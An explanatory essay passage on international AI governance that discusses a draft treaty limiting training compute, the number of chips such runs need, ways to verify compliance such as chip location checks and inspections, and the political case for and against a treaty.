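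Aviation works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell below international standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing American flights but could not add new ones until September 2023, even if they had done nothing wrong. This gave them a good reason to press their government for better regulation.

Certification would also make it easier for countries to recognise one another's licences, so developers would not have to repeat the same tests in every market. Government testing institutes from Britain, Japan, Kenya and several other countries already run some joint tests through an international network, though membership creates no legal duties. But the United States does not license frontier models, so other countries have no American licence to recognise.

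A shared research centre could take two forms. The more modest one resembles CERN, the European physics laboratory, and would let scientists from many countries study AI safety together. Companies would carry on as before, because the centre would have no control over what they develop. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposes the other form, a consortium that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop developing it.

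If only one laboratory were allowed to do large training runs, an inspector who found one anywhere else would know it was a violation, whatever its purpose, as with nuclear plants under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But governments would have to take the work away from some of the world's most valuable companies and then agree on who runs the laboratory. A thief or a dishonest director would also need to compromise only one institution.

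The most detailed draft treaty comes from Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that:

- bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model;
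- monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- limits later training of an existing model to 10^23 operations;
- moves any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site;
- forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to verify.

People could still use existing models. Members could act against a country or group that broke the limits, using sabotage or force as a last resort. By the proposal's own account, governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

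| Arrangement | Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Protecting human rights from AI's risks | Other members | Their own reports | None fixed |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Not yet defined | Each other | What each chooses to share | None |
| Certification of countries | National regulators | Meeting minimum standards | International body | Audits of regulators | Loss of trade |
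| Single shared laboratory | Its directors | Safe research | Member governments | Access to the work | Depends on its charter |
| Draft treaty on training | States | Keeping training under the limits | Other members | Chip records, inspections, intelligence | Penalties, up to force |

### How many chips a large training run needs

All the methods of verifying a training limit depend on how many chips a run needs. The calculation is:

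chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers have commonly used for training. In practice they get perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations in that time.

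A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, needs about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. About 8,000 H100s could finish the same run in a year, and about 13,000 chips two and a half times as fast could finish it in 90 days.

A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, and those chips would fit in one large room. That is why the draft treaty covers such small clusters. Someone trying to evade it with 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit.

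A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, training that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. A legal run of 10^24 operations would match today's run of 10^26 after about four and a half years. The negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more ordinary work. They could also try to slow the improvements, which is why the draft treaty restricts research. Restrictions on research are much harder to verify, because a researcher can develop a better method on a small computer.

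### Verification step by step

Large data centres that house AI chips are easy to find. Analysts already estimate their size from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and from building and power permits. Sales and customs records also help, because very few companies make the best chips. Small sites are much harder to find. If a country owned the equivalent of 5 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% would equal 50,000 H100s, more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

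Chips in one country can also be used from another. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres and get another 7% from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites these estimates, which were made before the effect of the new American rules was clear. Inspectors would need to know who rents the chips as well as where they are.

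One remedy is to make chips report their location. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne explain the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The basic technique works now, but a treaty would need chips whose owners cannot extract the signing key and use it elsewhere, and a way to deal with the many older chips.

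Governments could immediately start requiring declarations of AI training runs. The EU already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets its computing threshold or they learn that it will. A treaty could require a declaration before training starts, listing the planned number of operations, the site and the chips. Declarations would show what honest developers are doing and make any undeclared run a violation in itself, but they would not reveal undeclared runs.

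**Inspecting data centres.** If the host country agreed, inspectors could already count chips, read serial numbers and compare electricity bills with declared use. It would be harder to work out what the chips were doing. Training usually makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions needs much smaller groups, so inspectors could look at the cables or limit the connections between groups. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers now train models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, which can look a lot like serving customers from the outside.

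**Monitoring how chips are used.** Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether chips are being used for secret AI training. Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would not have to check every chip. If a site secretly used 32,000 of its 100,000 chips for training, checking one random chip would miss this 68% of the time, but checking 12 would miss it only about 1% of the time.

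The arithmetic assumes that the developer cannot forge the records. No treaty system like this exists yet, and engineers still have to make the equipment hard to tamper with, reproduce calculations that vary slightly between runs, and keep inspectors from copying the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely separate ways to verify compliance. Some use security features inside chips, some attach monitoring devices to them, and some rely on people. Many of these technologies still have to be built or properly tested. The attached devices could at least cover chips that companies have already bought.

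**Protecting whistleblowers** requires law more than research. A secret project would employ engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in this way. California's SB 53 protects reports to American authorities, but an employee who gave technical details to a foreign inspector could break trade secret or export laws. A treaty would have to oblige members to permit such reports and to offer asylum to people whose own countries would still punish them for reporting.

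### When each side would keep the agreement

A government that accepts a limit on AI gives up something valuable if the other side cheats. Suppose two countries each value a working agreement at 60, an unrestricted race at 0, and a secret lead at 100. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes its work and both get 0. If the probability of being caught in time is *d*, cheating is worth 100 × (1 − *d*) on average. Keeping the agreement is therefore better if *d* is more than 40%.

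If a secret lead were worth 1,000, because the winner could dominate the world, *d* would have to exceed 94%. No known system of AI verification can guarantee that. But if a government thought its own superintelligence would probably escape its control, the secret lead could be worth less than 60. The government would then have no reason to cheat, even without inspectors, and would mainly need to be convinced that the other side saw the danger in the same way. Leaders' beliefs about loss of control therefore affect the chances of a treaty at least as much as satellite monitoring does.

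The American and Chinese governments both seem to value leading in AI highly. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their advantage because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China, which is behind, would fear a limit that kept it in second place. An agreement would be more stable if it capped both countries' largest training runs at the same level and let either country resume larger runs as soon as the other blocked inspections.

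Inspections can also do harm if they reveal too much. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that the danger could increase when the teams knew more about one another's progress. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. Inspections would be safer if inspectors confirmed that a training run was under the limit without disclosing how capable the model is.

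Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might restrain one another without a treaty, because each could sabotage a rival's project before it gave the rival an overwhelming advantage. But a government would have to find the project first, and its rival might treat sabotage as an act of war. A treaty with inspectors would let both sides have a suspicious building inspected instead of attacking it.

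### What states without frontier developers want

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but their hospitals and government websites are exposed to models trained elsewhere. These countries have also had little say in how AI is governed internationally. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all of them.

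Poorer governments mostly ask for access to computing power, training for their own experts, and models that work in their languages. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to help them. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presented as a way to share AI with developing countries. Poorer governments may well suspect that a limit on training AI models would protect countries that already have strong ones. An AI treaty could follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and offer them approved models and computing power in return for accepting inspections.

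The delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach suggests that a country that bears the risk could also reasonably demand a direct warning within a fixed time, and compensation for the damage. It could demand both without having an AI industry of its own. The US-China channel would not help such a country unless the two governments agreed to pass warnings on.

A few smaller states have influence because they control part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The Dutch foreign minister also opposed an American bill that would further limit exports of chipmaking equipment to China. If a treaty depended on counting new chips, the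 Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to take part, and they could ask for a share in running it.

### The case against a treaty

A treaty limited to the largest training runs could probably be verified, because for now those runs need tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sceptics are right that nobody could verify a complete ban on dangerous research, or limits on small training runs if efficiency keeps improving. A treaty on the largest runs could still be worth having for several years, provided its members treated it as a way to gain time and did not expect the same size threshold to work indefinitely.

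Treaties also tend to be slow, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was, and a U.S. president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Governments can reach agreements faster when they want to. In July 1963, after five years of failed talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer came in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But few companies made those chemicals, and they could soon sell substitutes. Frontier AI has no substitute that its developers would value as much. The test ban is therefore the more useful precedent, and it suggests starting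 with the few things that both sides can already check.

The objection that enforcement would concentrate power is harder to answer. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His motives are partly commercial, but an agency that could track every large computer system and forbid certain research would have extraordinary power. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit would cover equipment that many universities own, worth roughly half a million dollars. A government could use inspections to steal secrets, or it could treat its critics' computing as a violation.

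Supporters reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power in whichever company or government wins, with no treaty to limit what the winner does. That is a good argument for some agreement, but not for giving one agency every power it might find useful. A treaty could confine inspectors to large computing clusters, let each side inspect the monitoring equipment, and expire unless its members renewed it. Each limit would make cheating easier, so negotiators would have to choose between catching smaller violations and creating an institution that fewer people have reason to fear.
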